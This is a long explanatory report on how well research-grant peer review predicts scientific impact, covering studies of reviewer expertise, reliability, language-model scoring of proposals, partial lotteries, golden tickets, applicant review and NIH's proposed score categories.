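| | Citations per year, years 1–5 | Citations per year, years 6–15 | Total after 5 years | Total after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional paper | 20 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Novel paper | 8 | 26 | 40 | 300 |

Reviewers who preferred the conventional project would seem to have chosen correctly after five years, but not after 15. In a study that stopped at five years, their bias against novelty would look like skill, because the lower score they gave the novel project correctly predicted fewer early citations.

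Some of the evidence that scores predict impact comes from the most recent grants in Li and Agha's study and from the 2009 stimulus grants, which had only a few years to gather citations. If reviewers do mark down novel projects, these short periods would make reviewers' scores look somewhat more accurate than they are.

The delay can also mislead reviewers. A panel that judges applicants by recent citations and journal prestige will underrate someone whose novel papers are not yet widely cited. The ERC's panels could have rejected scientists with novel work for this reason, even if no member disliked novelty.

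## Does the forecast come from the proposal, the applicant or the reviewer's expertise?

A reviewer can base a score on the written proposal, on the applicant's record, or on what they already know about the field. Some of the forecast comes from the record. In Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas*, controlling for applicants' earlier papers and citations removed about a quarter of the link between scores and citations. The other three quarters could come from the proposal or from the reviewers' expertise, but researchers can't tell which from a panel's final score. They would need each reviewer's score and some measure of what that reviewer knew.

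### Reviewers who work on the topic

In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (2024), Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj analysed 16,636 scores that 72 reviewers gave to 5,769 proposals between 2012 and 2018. The proposals were for grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research and the world's largest private funder of science. Its reviewers sit on committees, but each gives a proposal a single score before the committee meets. Franzoni and colleagues divided each score by the average for its funding call and sorted the results into fifths, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

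They measured expertise with BERT, a language model that can turn a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They made one list from a proposal's title and summary and another from the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's earlier papers. Then they calculated how closely the two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

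The two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. In the foundation's data, similarities ranged from 0.29 to 0.96. For example, a specialist in hormones and metabolism would have a similarity of 0.93 with a proposal about treating pre-diabetes, 0.78 with one about bowel cancer and 0.41 with one about brain disorders. Franzoni and colleagues classed a reviewer as an expert on a proposal if the similarity was at least 0.829, as it was for a quarter of the reviewer-proposal pairs. The same reviewer could therefore count as an expert on one proposal but not on another.

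Only 2,495 of the scores belonged to proposals that won funding and so had outcomes to measure. To correct for this selection, Franzoni and colleagues used the economist James Heckman's two-stage method. The first stage uses all the scores to estimate each proposal's chance of funding. The second relates scores to outcomes among the funded proposals, with a correction that depends on how unlikely the funding was. Proposals funded despite poor scores tend to have strengths that their scores don't reflect, and the correction is meant to offset these.

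The method requires a variable that affects the chance of funding but not the research itself. Franzoni and colleagues chose the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 proposals a month, and argued that busy reviewers judge less carefully. This is debatable, because proposals were less likely to win funding when their reviewers were busy, and carelessness alone would not obviously cause that. Workload also depends on how many people apply, and large calls may attract different kinds of projects. The exact estimates are therefore uncertain, but the main pattern also appeared in an ordinary regression, so it doesn't depend on the correction.

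That pattern is a large difference between close experts and everyone else. For all reviewers together, a score one fifth worse went with about 11% fewer citations, which could be chance, and scores did not clearly predict the number of papers or the attention they got from the press and social media. For close experts, a score one fifth worse went with about 46% fewer citations. For other reviewers the figure was 8%, which is indistinguishable from zero. (Franzoni and colleagues report 63% for close experts, but they read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage, which overstates large effects.)

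An appendix to the paper splits the reviewers more finely. The table converts its coefficients into percentages.

| Closeness of reviewer to proposal | Citations, for a score one fifth worse | Papers, for a score one fifth worse |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant quarter | +1% | +3% |
| Second quarter | −26% | −13% |
| Third quarter | −20% | −7% |
| Closest quarter | −51% | −21% |

Forecasting skill does not seem to be limited to close experts, since reviewers in the middle of the range also seem to have had some. Scores from the most distant quarter of reviewers, who read the same applications, did not predict later citations.

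Franzoni and colleagues also tested whether eminent scientists made better forecasts. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores predicted outcomes no better than other reviewers' scores. Reviewers with expertise close to the proposal's topic also had more influence, and their scores did predict outcomes better.

These results are probably less precise than reported. Several reviewers scored each proposal, so the 2,495 scores cover only about 1,000 projects, and Franzoni and colleagues report no adjustment for this. The foundation's staff chose reviewers partly for their expertise. If they found close experts mainly for mainstream proposals, and mainstream projects are easier to predict, the experts would look more skilled than they are. Comparing each reviewer's scores on near and distant topics reduces this problem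 but does not remove it.

### Are experts right when they say no?

A reviewer who rates every project too highly can still rank the projects well. Franzoni and colleagues therefore also measured reviewers' errors. They sorted the funded projects' outcomes into fifths and took the distance between each project's fifth and the reviewer's score. If a reviewer placed a project in the fourth fifth and it ended up in the third, the error is 1. They concluded that close experts are accurate when they rate a proposal negatively but make large errors when they rate it positively.

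The table gives the average errors for citations. The second column shows the error to expect if outcomes were unrelated to scores and every project were equally likely to land in any fifth.

| Reviewer's score | Error if outcomes were random | Close experts | Other reviewers | Number of close experts' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 2.0 | 2.20 | 1.97 | 413 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 195 |
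| 3 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 60 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 8 |
| 5 (worst) | 2.0 | 0.83 | 2.10 | 6 |

The claim about negative scores rests on very little data, because the foundation funded few projects that close experts disliked. Only 14 of the close experts' scores on funded projects were in the bottom two fifths. The paper's regression implies that close experts were more accurate from the third fifth down, but it fits a straight line through all five fifths, so the hundreds of good scores largely determine its estimates for the bad ones. In the third fifth, the raw averages show that close experts were slightly less accurate than other reviewers.

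The errors on positive scores involve many more projects, but the measure itself creates some of them. About half of all scores on funded projects were in the best fifth, while only a fifth of the outcomes could be. Even a perfect ranking would therefore give an average error of about 0.8 on the top scores. This doesn't explain why close experts' top scores were further off than other people's. The projects they reviewed had fewer citations at every score, which could mean that they overrate their own field, or that they had reviewed smaller grants. (Close experts did tend to review smaller requests, although the regression adjusts for size.)

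Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their area, favour ideas that fit their expectations, or deliberately promote their own field. A taste for novelty doesn't seem to explain the bias, since experts did not generally favour novel proposals. If the bias is real, adding more close experts to a panel would not cancel it, because they would all share it. But the evidence on the direction of the bias is mixed. The foundation's close experts gave slightly better scores than other reviewers, whereas Boudreau and colleagues, who assigned reviewers at random, found that those closest to the topic were harsher.

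Random assignment would also help to settle whether expertise improves forecasts. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a trial of this in December 2025. Every participant must be competent to judge at least one proposal close to their own work and one further away, and is randomly assigned one of the two kinds. They then predict the project's impact directly, which avoids the question of whether an ordinary score is meant as a forecast. The planned sample is at least 490 evaluations, enough to detect a difference in average error of about a third of a standard deviation. In February 2026 the trial was still under way, and Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, were inviting other researchers to guess the result. The short schedule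 suggests that the projects are already finished. If so, experts whose work is close to a project may recognise it and seem better at forecasting than they are.

### Knowledge and favouritism at NIH

A reviewer's expertise and loyalties are hard to separate, since both come from years of work in the same field. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also biased in favour of those projects. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

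*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier draft, describes the method in detail and covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more often, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse the effect of the relationship with the applicant's quality. She therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members, but by different numbers of permanent members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones.

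Li could also estimate the quality of unfunded applications. NIH expects so much preliminary work for an R01 that applicants often propose research they have nearly finished, and they publish it whether or not they win the grant. For each application, Li looked for papers by the applicant with titles and abstracts that matched the application's title, kept those that appeared too soon after the review for the grant to have affected them, and counted their citations.

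These data can separate the effects of reviewers' knowledge and bias because knowledge widens the gap in funding rates between strong and weak applications, while bias raises both rates. In an invented example, a panel funds 10% of weak applications and 30% of strong ones when no permanent member knows the applicant's work. If a permanent member who knows the work has better information but no bias, the rates might become 5% and 35%. With bias but no better information, they might rise to perhaps 15% and 35%. With both, they would be 10% and 40%.

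In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But panels were also much better at distinguishing strong work from weak when at least one permanent member knew the applicant's work. Franzoni and colleagues summarise the published paper as finding that such panels were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. The last case of the example shows the same pattern, because favouritism leads the panel to fund weak applications that it would otherwise have used its better information to reject.

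The two studies therefore agree that experts know more about proposals in their own area and approve them too readily, but disagree about whether experts are good at spotting weak ones. Li's study is more reliable on that point because it has a larger sample and includes data on unfunded applications. Her result is weaker evidence about the value of reading a proposal, because a reviewer who cites an applicant has read that person's earlier papers and may be relying on knowledge of the applicant rather than of the plan.

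Excluding closely linked reviewers seems to have a modest practical effect. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that it would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. She also warned that favouritism could make science look closed to outsiders and discourage newcomers, an effect that citation counts would not measure.

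### Taking the proposal away

The most direct way to find out what the proposal text contributes is to withhold it from some reviewers. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment in which the Dutch Research Council did this, in the first round of a 2018 competition for €800,000 grants in the social sciences and humanities, with 182 applications.

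Besides its 58 regular panellists, the council recruited 41 others whose scores would not affect funding. All of them saw the applicants' CVs. Twenty of the extra panellists, chosen at random, also received the full proposals, while the other 21 received only a one-paragraph summary of each. Everyone scored the applicant, the proposed research and its potential use to society.

Simsek and colleagues reasoned that if a proposal's text contains useful information, two people should agree more when both have read it than when only one has. They checked whether an extra panellist and a regular panellist ranked pairs of applications in the same order. Two people who scored at random would agree on half the pairs.

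| Score | Both had the full text | Only the regular panellist had it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| Applicant | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Proposed research | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Use to society | 52.6% | 53.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Simsek and colleagues conclude that panels could make similar selections from a CV and a summary. Even when both panellists had the full text, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53.4% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. They agreed more about the applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the 53.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, and the 58.9% agreement on overall scores to about 0.28.

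The experiment was small, though, and the ranking test on its own can't rule out a large effect. The overall scores of two full readers agreed 8.9 points more often than chance, and withholding the text removed 3.7 of those points. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the text could account for all of that agreement or none of it.

In a second, more precise test, Simsek and colleagues measured the average gap between two panellists' overall scores, after putting all panellists on a common scale. The gap was 0.93 when both had the text and 0.89 when only one did, so withholding the text made no visible difference. If withholding it had eliminated the agreement between panellists, the gap should have risen to about 1.13, which is far outside the margin of error. The text may still have a moderate effect on the scores, but probably not an overwhelming one.

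The results apply to first impressions. The council's later rounds involve outside experts, who read more closely and might rely more on the full text. Since everyone saw a summary, the experiment tested the value of the details rather than of having an idea.

The experiment also can't show whether the text improves forecasts, because Simsek and colleagues did not follow the projects. If withholding the text had left every ranking exactly the same, the text could not have improved the panel's forecasts. But the experiment compared levels of agreement, and panellists can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose a famous university on a CV impresses all of them but makes no difference to the research. Panellists without the text would still agree with those who had it, even if those with the text made better forecasts.

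Some of the text's influence may have little to do with the research it describes. *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* finds that features of the writing in the abstract, project description and CV affect scores, though they explain only a moderate share of the variation. This result, too, is about scores rather than what the projects produced.

Funders could draw opposite lessons from this evidence. In *Experimenting with Grant Peer Review*, van den Besselaar and Mom (2026) list reviewing only the abstract and CV among the proposals for saving reviewers' time. They also argue that reviewers of a plan have to look at past performance because there is no output to judge yet. By contrast, in a programme for unconventional research run by Denmark's Villum Foundation, reviewers see only an anonymous proposal, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*.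 Following the winners of both kinds of competition would be informative, though the applicants might differ too much for a fair comparison.

### Language models as readers of proposals

Researchers can use language models to test what a reader can get from the text alone. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. They gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach, leaving out the section on the team. For the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, they averaged ten scores for each application, each produced with slightly different instructions.

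The model's average scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the human reviewers' average scores. Its correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Panellists later scored the shortlisted applications, and the model's correlation with a single panellist was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panellists. But the panellists had already seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which would tend to make their opinions more similar.

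These figures measure agreement with people, and the study doesn't show which applications led to good research. They do suggest that much of what two reviewers agree on can be seen in the text, without any other knowledge of the applicant. The comparison gives the model a slight advantage, because averaging ten scores removes noise that a single human score still contains. But Thelwall and colleagues had to use models small enough to run offline, for confidentiality, and these are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

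This result fits the Dutch experiment if strong applicants also tend to write strong proposals. Someone who read only the proposal text would then reach similar conclusions to someone who read only the CV and a summary, and removing either source would make little difference.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The highest correlation with the experts' scores was 0.33, when Gemma 3 27B read only the title and summary. With the full text, it fell to 0.24. The drop could be due to chance in a sample this small, but there is no sign that the full text helped.

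Agreement with these reviewers is a doubtful goal. Wennerås and Wold (1997) studied the same competition and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a system that gathers the evidence in an application under each review criterion and drafts an assessment for a person to check. Its developers compared the results with the judgements of a foundation's reviewers, so this study also tested agreement. They checked the system's claims as well, and point out that a plausible score can rest on an arithmetic error or on evidence that belongs under another criterion.

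Thelwall and colleagues mention one study that did measure outcomes. It found that older machine-learning methods predicted the results of projects at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, fairly well, but it did not compare the predictions with expert scores. Anyone who repeats such a test with language models will have to choose the projects carefully, because a model's training data may include the papers that came out of an old proposal. Its output would then draw on the known outcome rather than forecast it.

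### Dividing the credit

The contributions of the proposal, the applicant and the reviewer's expertise can't be separated exactly, because a proposal is more informative to some reviewers than to others. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the reviewers furthest from the topic read the same written case as the close experts, but their scores did not predict later impact, so the text alone was not enough. The close experts' success doesn't prove that they learned much from the text, since they may have already known which methods were working, which rivals were ahead or how good the applicant was. To measure how much the text contributes, a trial would have to give experts and non-experts either the full text or a summary, then follow the projects for years. The Dutch council varied the text but did not measure outcomes, and the new trial by Franzoni and Stanaj varies only expertise.

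After Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's record, three quarters of the link between NIH scores and citations remained. The written case for the proposed research can hardly account for more than that, and it probably accounts for much less, because the remainder also reflects what reviewers knew from other sources and results the applicant already had. Such preliminary data can predict success even if that case adds nothing.

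The written proposal probably contributes something to the forecast, but how much depends on who reads it. The panel may have no member with closely related expertise when a proposal is unusual, and the foundation's data suggest that the score would then be a very weak predictor of how the project turns out.

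## How much of a funding decision is luck, and what can funders do about it?

If a funder sent the same applications to a second set of equally qualified reviewers, more than half of the winners would typically change. Roughly that much turnover is expected when review scores are unreliable and money is short. Funders are trying lotteries, letting a single reviewer override the others, giving programme directors more power, and having applicants review each other. There is no good evidence yet that any of these methods selects better research than ranking by average review score, although a lottery among the close calls would probably do very little harm.

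### The same applications, other reviewers

Cole, Cole and Simon ran the first large test in 1981, at the US National Science Foundation. According to *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016), they found that a proposal's chance of funding depended largely on which reviewers read it. In a later Canadian study by Mayo and colleagues, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the funding cut-off 9 to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

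Graves and colleagues (2011) repeatedly resampled the panel scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which had funded 620 of them. The resampling imitated the effect of using different reviewers. Wang reports that 59% of the 620 funded applications missed out on funding in at least some of the resamples, while 9% of all the applications, or about 250, were funded in every one.

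The 59% includes every funded grant that lost in at least one draw, whether it lost in one out of a thousand or in half of them, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the money went to the wrong projects. But resampling understates luck in one respect, because it reuses the scores that got the winners funded, which are biased in their favour in a way that new reviewers' scores would not be.

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real NIH applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.08 for reviewers' preliminary scores. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so members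 of the same panel came to agree more, while agreement between different panels was no better than chance.

These results come from only 25 applications, all of which NIH eventually funded, some at once and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers who can't rank these applications might still agree on which others are too weak to fund.

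In a much larger study that also covers rejected applications, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so differences between applications accounted for only 18 to 29% of the variance in scores. Averaging the three to five reviews each application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

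Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed mostly because they reacted differently to particular applications, not because some were harsher overall. Putting every reviewer's scores on a common scale reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because they notice more to argue about or because funders send them the harder cases.

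Reviewers also seem to agree more readily on rejections. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82% of the weaker applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance alone would produce some of this gap. If two reviewers each approved a quarter of applications at random, each would reject 75% of the applications the other rejected, but approve only 25% of those the other approved.

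Reviewer disagreement is not a problem in every programme. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement, even before discussion, among the experts who assessed proposals for a European Union scheme that supports researchers' training and mobility. Such results are hard to compare because studies measure agreement differently, but they give a funder reason to check how reliable its own reviews are before assuming that reliability is low.

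### How unreliability limits a forecast

Random disagreement weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes. The standard formula for this weakening, called attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(score reliability × outcome reliability)

Suppose the true correlation between review scores and outcomes is 0.5. This is the correlation we would see if an unlimited number of reviewers scored each application and we could measure its outcome without error. At the Research Council of Norway, the largest of the four funders, a single review has a reliability of 0.23 and the average of three or four has a reliability of 0.50. The correlation between that average and a perfectly measured outcome would be 0.5 × √0.50, or about 0.35. If we used citations to measure the outcome, and their reliability as a measure of impact were 0.6, the correlation would drop to 0.5 × √(0.50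 × 0.6), or 0.27.

The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of reviewers, assuming the outcome is measured perfectly. The last column also assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the funder supports 15% of applications.

| Reviewers per application | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Correlation if the true one is 0.5 | Winners that a second set of reviewers would also choose |
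|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 24% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 58% |

Adding reviewers makes decisions more repeatable but improves predictions of later impact only modestly. Going from three or four reviewers to eleven triples the work and raises the correlation between scores and later impact by about a quarter. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the four funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good", and they consider this impractical.

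Reliability also falls when the applications are similar in quality. If the variance in true merit equals the variance in the errors, reliability is 0.50. Among finalists with only a quarter of that variance in merit and the same errors, reliability is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.20, and the correlation between scores and any outcome cannot exceed 0.45. A funder with a low success rate makes most of its difficult choices among applications like these.

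Even so, unreliability can't be the main reason that NIH scores predict so little. The correlation between scores and citations among funded grants is about 0.09. If the reliability of those scores were as low as 0.20, using an unlimited number of reviewers to remove random error would raise the correlation only to 0.09 ÷ √0.20, or about 0.20. Scores would still leave most of the variation in citations among funded grants unexplained.

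Other ways to improve reliability have a mixed record. In a randomised trial at the Australian council, using two independent panels made decisions on early-career fellowships more reliable and led reviewers to put less weight on track records, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Training looks less promising. A review cited by Hesselberg and colleagues found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training, for grants and journals combined, and no method that clearly worked.

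### Drawing lots among the close calls

In a partial lottery, the funder uses peer review to screen proposals and then draws at random among those judged close in merit, because reviewers can't tell which of them are better. Fang and Casadevall proposed this for NIH after they and Bowen reanalyzed Li and Agha's data and found that scores barely predicted which good applications would lead to highly cited papers.

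They argue that a lottery would reduce bias and the power of single reviewers, since one bad score can keep an application from being funded when only the top tenth are. This applies only to the draw itself, because reviewers who are biased against an applicant can still exclude them at the screening stage.

Fang and Casadevall also compare a lottery to an index fund, which often does as well as professional stock pickers. The comparison is weak because proposals have no equivalent of share prices, which already reflect what other investors know and so let an index fund do without analysts.

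The practical difficulty is deciding which proposals go into the draw. Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2022) developed a method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that bases this decision on the uncertainty in the scores. A statistical model treats each score as a combination of the proposal's quality, the reviewer's habits and random error. It then gives each proposal a best estimate of its rank and a range of plausible ranks. The funder accepts proposals whose range lies entirely above the funding line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and draws lots among the rest.

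In this invented example, the funder can afford four of eight proposals, so the line is at the estimated rank of the fourth, 4.2.

| Proposal | Estimated rank | Plausible ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1–2 | Funded |
| B | 2.0 | 1–3 | Funded |
| C | 3.6 | 3–5 | Draw |
| D | 4.2 | 3–6 | Draw |
| E | 4.6 | 3–6 | Draw |
| F | 5.4 | 4–7 | Draw |
| G | 7.2 | 6–8 | Rejected |
| H | 7.7 | 7–8 | Rejected |

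The lottery funds two of C, D, E and F. An ordinary ranking would have funded C and D, although F might well be better than either. The number of proposals in the lottery depends partly on how wide a range the funder asks for. If the funder wants to be very sure before calling one proposal better than another, nearly all proposals enter the lottery.

The method works best within one panel. *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking* applied a similar model to the Marie Curie proposals and found that each panel had its own grading habits. The mathematics panel was especially reluctant to give high scores.

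A lottery limited to applications near the funding cutoff should reduce citations very little. Suppose NIH funded everything up to the 10th percentile and chose half of the applications between the 10th and the 20th by lottery. The average percentile of the lottery winners would be 15, compared with 12.5 if NIH kept going down the list. At Li and Agha's estimate of about 2% fewer citations per percentile point, the lottery winners would have about 5% fewer citations. Since they would be a third of the grants, total citations would fall by less than 2%. A funder might reasonably accept that in exchange for fairness or shorter panel meetings.

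A lottery across a wide range of scores would waste more information than a narrow one, since average scores still helped to predict citations among the rejected AI papers that Wang studied. But some of those papers were very weak, and funders normally use a quality threshold to exclude weak proposals before a draw.

Researchers tend to reject funding by pure chance but accept a draw among applications that have passed peer review, according to survey evidence that Wang cites. The Health Research Council of New Zealand runs one of its schemes this way, and applicants to that scheme favour the draw by about two to one.

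A lottery also makes it easier to find out whether grants work. Because chance decides who wins, researchers can estimate the effect of the money by comparing how winners and losers of the draw do later.

### Letting one reviewer overrule the rest

An alternative to drawing lots is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has given one to each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request. The idea appeals to funders who worry that averaging reviewers' scores penalises risky projects.

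Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use their tickets. In Swiss data that Wang analysed, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. The tickets' value depends on whether the enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the average score leaves out.

Wang tested this in September 2026 on 10,625 papers that reviewers rejected from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes the individual scores of rejected papers, and many of these papers later appear elsewhere and gather citations. Wang supposed that each year's conference had room for 10% more papers than it accepted, and compared several rules for choosing the extra papers.

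The rule that imitates a golden ticket favors papers with a large gap between their best and second-best scores. A paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 has a gap of 4, while one with 6, 6 and 5 has no gap. Wang also adjusted the gap for the average score and the number of reviewers, so that the rule would measure one reviewer's enthusiasm and not general approval. The table shows each rule's advantage over a lottery, in percentile points of citations two years later.

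| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Advantage over a lottery | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Best single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The average score beat the override rule by 7.75 points, and the override rule did about as well as a lottery. In a second test, Wang paired papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. Only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, that reviewer's support made almost no difference to citations (0.17 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 either way).

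Golden tickets may work a little better than they appear to in the table. A reviewer with only one ticket would probably save it for a favourite, and choosing papers by their best single score worked nearly as well as using the average. However, the best score had no advantage once Wang adjusted for the average, so the average already includes the information in an enthusiast's support. A real reviewer might also know things that aren't reflected in a score, and would have to think harder about using a scarce ticket than about giving an 8.

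Three larger problems may limit how well the result applies to grants. The reviewers were judging finished papers, whose results they could see, rather than proposals. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The test also compared average citations, whereas people usually argue for golden tickets because they rescue a few exceptional projects. A rule could find more of those projects than a lottery would, even if it did no better on average.

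The little evidence from actual grants is no more encouraging. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined the same 227 biomedical awards that Gallo and colleagues studied and found that those whose reviewers disagreed did not have higher citations. But the sample is small, and it excludes the rejected proposals that a golden ticket would save.

### Giving the decision to one official

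At the US energy research agency ARPA-E, reviewers score proposals, but programme directors choose the projects and don't have to follow the ranking. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. According to Wang, the resulting projects showed no significant loss in short-term performance.

This study is the closest thing to outcome evidence on whether an official can safely override a panel. It suggests that directors can choose more adventurous projects without an obvious drop in short-term performance. It doesn't show that directors choose better projects than a ranking or a lottery would, because it didn't compare the three at the same budget. Short-term performance is also a poor test of creative projects, whose main benefits may come late or not at all.

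The result is compatible with Wang's finding that disagreement predicts little about citations. If reviewers' scores can't separate the projects near the funding line, a director can choose among them on some other basis without losing much impact, even with no special skill in forecasting. But that basis could be anything, including a fondness for familiar institutions.

### Applicants as each other's reviewers

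In 2024 Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tested whether applicants could replace the panel. The trial covered 140 interdisciplinary proposals in the humanities and social sciences (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026, *Applicants as reviewers*). The 323 applicants each reviewed four or five proposals by other people, so each proposal received about ten reviews. The foundation dropped each proposal's highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest. In the ordinary process, which ran in parallel, staff cut the list to 70, pairs of panellists reviewed those, and the panel discussed 42.

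The applicants' scores selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.8 proposals, so the two methods agreed somewhat. The foundation agreed to fund both sets.

Nearly all of that agreement was about which proposals were good enough to discuss. Eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's discussion, compared with three expected by chance. Three of those eight won funding, and about two would have if the panel had picked its eleven winners at random from the 42 proposals it discussed. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with reviewers being able to identify a promising group but not agree on the best proposals within it.

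Butters and colleagues also resampled the applicants' reviews 500 times, much as Graves and colleagues had done in Australia. On average, 5.5 of the ten winners kept their places, and no proposal won every time. Differences between proposals accounted for only 8.9% of the variance in scores, while differences in how generously reviewers scored overall accounted for 20%. Dropping the extreme scores raised the proposals' share to 19.1% and lowered the reviewers' share to 9.2%, but this improvement is partly automatic, because the remaining scores are necessarily closer together.

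Averaging many reviews partly made up for the low reliability of each one. The average of ten reviews, each with a reliability of 0.089, has a reliability of about 0.49, roughly what the Research Council of Norway gets from three or four. Applicants also rated their own fit with the subject about as highly as the panellists did, but only 51% later thought the reviews they received showed good expertise.

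The main gain was speed, since applicants finished reviewing in about six weeks, while the panel process took 13 to 14. But the total work was 1,763 hours, compared with 279 for the panel process, and the foundation had in effect shifted most of it to the applicants. Applicants also have a reason to give their rivals low scores. A small number gave consistently low scores, which the averaging method mostly excluded. A funder could prevent the problem by having applicants review only proposals from a pool they aren't competing in.

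It is too early to say which set of winners will produce better research, and with only about ten projects in each set, the answer may never be clear. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) say in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* that a second phase with other funders has begun.

### NIH turns away from scores

NIH has responded to imperfect scores by giving its staff more discretion. On November 21, 2025, it announced the end of paylines, according to COSSA's *ICYMI*, a notice from an association of US social science groups. NIH said institutes must now consider peer review "in its entirety", along with their own priorities, applicants' career stages and the geographic spread of funding.

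On August 14, 2026, NIH proposed to go further. Panels would continue to score applications, but NIH would use the final scores only to sort them into three categories:

| Category | Position among applications |
|---|---|
| Most competitive | Top 25% |
| Competitive | 26–50% |
| Not discussed | Bottom half |

NIH would keep an application's overall score and percentile within the review office. The applicant, the programme staff who recommend grants, the institute leaders who award them, and the advisory council would still see the critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria.

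A working group of NIH leaders recommended the change after reviewing studies of how well scores predict scientific outcomes. One of the group's premises was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". NIH also argues that without a number to rely on, staff would pay more attention to reviewers' comments and use their own expertise.

The premise is correct, but it doesn't justify this proposal, whose top category would group the 1st percentile with the 25th. Scores are weakest at separating applications near the funding line and most informative among the very best. At Li and Agha's estimate of 2% per percentile point, two applications 20 points apart in the top category would differ by about a third in expected citations.

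The loss in impact depends on how well staff choose. NIH's overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 budget year, according to *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer. If NIH funded the best-scored 13%, their average percentile would be about 6.5. If it picked at random from the top category, the average would be 12.5, and the grants would be expected to get 11 to 16% fewer citations, depending on which of Li and Agha's estimates is used. Staff who read the critiques carefully should do better than random. But there is little evidence on how well staff predict impact, and a Swiss-style lottery would deal with uncertain scores while still funding the clear winners.

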